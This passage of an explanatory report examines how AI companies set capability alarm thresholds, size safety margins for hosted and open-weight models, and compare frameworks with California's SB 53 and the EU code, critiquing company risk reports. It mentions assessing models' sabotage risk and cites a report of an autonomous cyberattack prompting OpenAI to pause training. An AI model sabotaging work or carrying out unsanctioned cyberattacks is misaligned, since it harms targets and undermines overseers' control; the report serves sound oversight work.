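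The company can also work backwards to decide when to raise the alarm. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level on one test and crosses it soon afterwards. The company doesn't find out until the next test, and then it still needs time to add safeguards. If the two delays total *m* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the alarm has to be set at 16 × 2^(−*m*/*d*) hours or lower. The table assumes that safeguards take three months to add. AISI's tests with large budgets imply the faster doubling time of 2.9 months.

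| Time between tests | Doubling time | Alarm level if the test draws out the full horizon | Alarm level if the test understates the horizon sevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.7 months | 6.6 hours | 57 minutes |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 4.2 hours | 36 minutes |
| 3 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.9 hours | 16 minutes |

A score of 2 hours on the small-budget test is above every figure in the last column, so the company should already have started adding safeguards. In this example, testing twice as often lets the company set the alarm threshold up to about twice as high, while a test that measures the full horizon lets it set the threshold seven times as high.

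The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. To allow for a jump of that size, the company would have to add seven months to *m*. With a test every three months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the alarm would then fall from 6.6 hours to about 2.4.

### Models that nobody can recall

If a company keeps a model on its own servers, the safety margin only has to cover improvements made before the company can test again and, if necessary, restrict access. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't recall them, so the margin has to cover any improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the model.

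Suppose better tools and further training double a given model's capability every year. A hosted model that its developer retests every three months then needs a safety margin of about 1.2-fold to cover the gains between tests, while a downloadable model that people use for three years needs an eightfold margin. METR warned in 2024 that theft creates the same problem, since thieves can keep improving their copy. A company with weak security should therefore use almost as large a margin for a hosted model as for a downloadable one.

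The margin can be limited, because attackers will probably switch to a better downloadable model when one appears. For the same reason, it made sense for OpenAI to compare gpt-oss with other downloadable models. But if every developer compares its release only with existing ones, the danger can grow through small steps that each look harmless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that companies measuring risk relative to their competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

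### What frameworks and laws require

The table compares three company frameworks with California's law SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Drawing out the model's abilities | Testing or reporting again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
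| OpenAI, April 2025 | Treats any one-time effort as a lower bound | Frequent automated tests and rarer deep ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Aims to give the model suitable scaffolding | Regular tests, with an alert level that it may change if progress speeds up |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | State-of-the-art methods that at least match what realistic attackers could do | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
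| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Leaves the method to the developer | Yearly review of the framework, and a report for each new or substantially modified model |

The EU code is the most specific about how to draw out a model's abilities, listing larger computing budgets, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Companies that sign it also agree to include a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that understate what a model can do, but the code doesn't specify the margin's size. Anthropic's wording has become less specific. Its 2024 policy required tests that matched the effort the company expected from attackers, whereas version 3.4 contains the more general promise in the table.

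Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vague promises, which are hard to break. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves.

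Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies had promised by 2025, not what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

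### Whether company reports support their conclusions

In 2025, Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies published high scores and then concluded that a model was safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but the company didn't state what score would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in weapons work because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages. The company gave results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

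METR found a related problem in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest estimate employees could choose was a chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe.

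Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

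Anthropic said the five had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on them, and it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. In February, Anthropic had conceded that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to report on the sabotage risk of every later frontier model clearly stronger than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that it would not rely on those judgements alone.

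Later reviewers got more access but could publish less of what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself thought was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* complains that the company's August report concedes several objections without changing its conclusions.

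Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect what companies did. That looks less true since OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

### What caution costs

The most visible drawback is delay. Johnson quotes Dario Amodei on Anthropic's "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", which included holding back some launches until the company could improve its filters against misuse. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. Customers also go without the withheld models, including defenders who could have used them to find flaws in their own software.

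A company that stops alone may not make the world safer. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delays only in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Every company could use the same argument to avoid stopping first. Still, a company may abandon a rule that is stricter than it is willing to follow before the rule is needed.

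False alarms also make people less willing to respond. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a precautionary rule flags all five along with 20% of the harmless ones. The company then gets 24 alarms, of which 19 are false, and its staff may start to ignore them. It can reduce this problem by responding to an alarm with more testing and tighter access at first, and with a halt only if the evidence gets stronger.

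A precautionary rule is impossible to satisfy if it demands proof of safety from tests that give only a lower bound on a model's capability. A company with such a rule will keep its safeguards on forever, whatever the score. A rule that responds to evidence has to specify how much testing effort is enough. For instance, a company could decide in advance to accept a failure as sufficient evidence if a specially trained version of the model had 50 million tokens per attempt and the testers were more skilled than the attackers the company worries about. It would also need to set an expiry date for the result, because better tools could make it obsolete.

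### Where evidence is missing

There is little evidence that any of these designs gives warning in time. A company could check a rule against its older models by counting how often the alarm would have come before a dangerous ability and how often it would have been false. An alarm set at 10% full or partial success on the Firefox test would have gone off for Opus 4.6, which reached 15.2%, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But that is one case, and it is easy to pick a threshold that works after seeing the results.

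Worst-case training needs a similar check. OpenAI could compare its specially trained versions of gpt-oss with the most capable versions outsiders have since made. If the outsiders' versions are much more capable, OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was too low.

Precautionary safeguards are the hardest to assess, because when no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one or the model may have been harmless anyway. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices used Opus 4 and other models without the usual safety filters, is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. Its result suggests that the extra protection may have been unnecessary against novices in 2025, but the trial was small and left out trained biologists, so it isn't conclusive.
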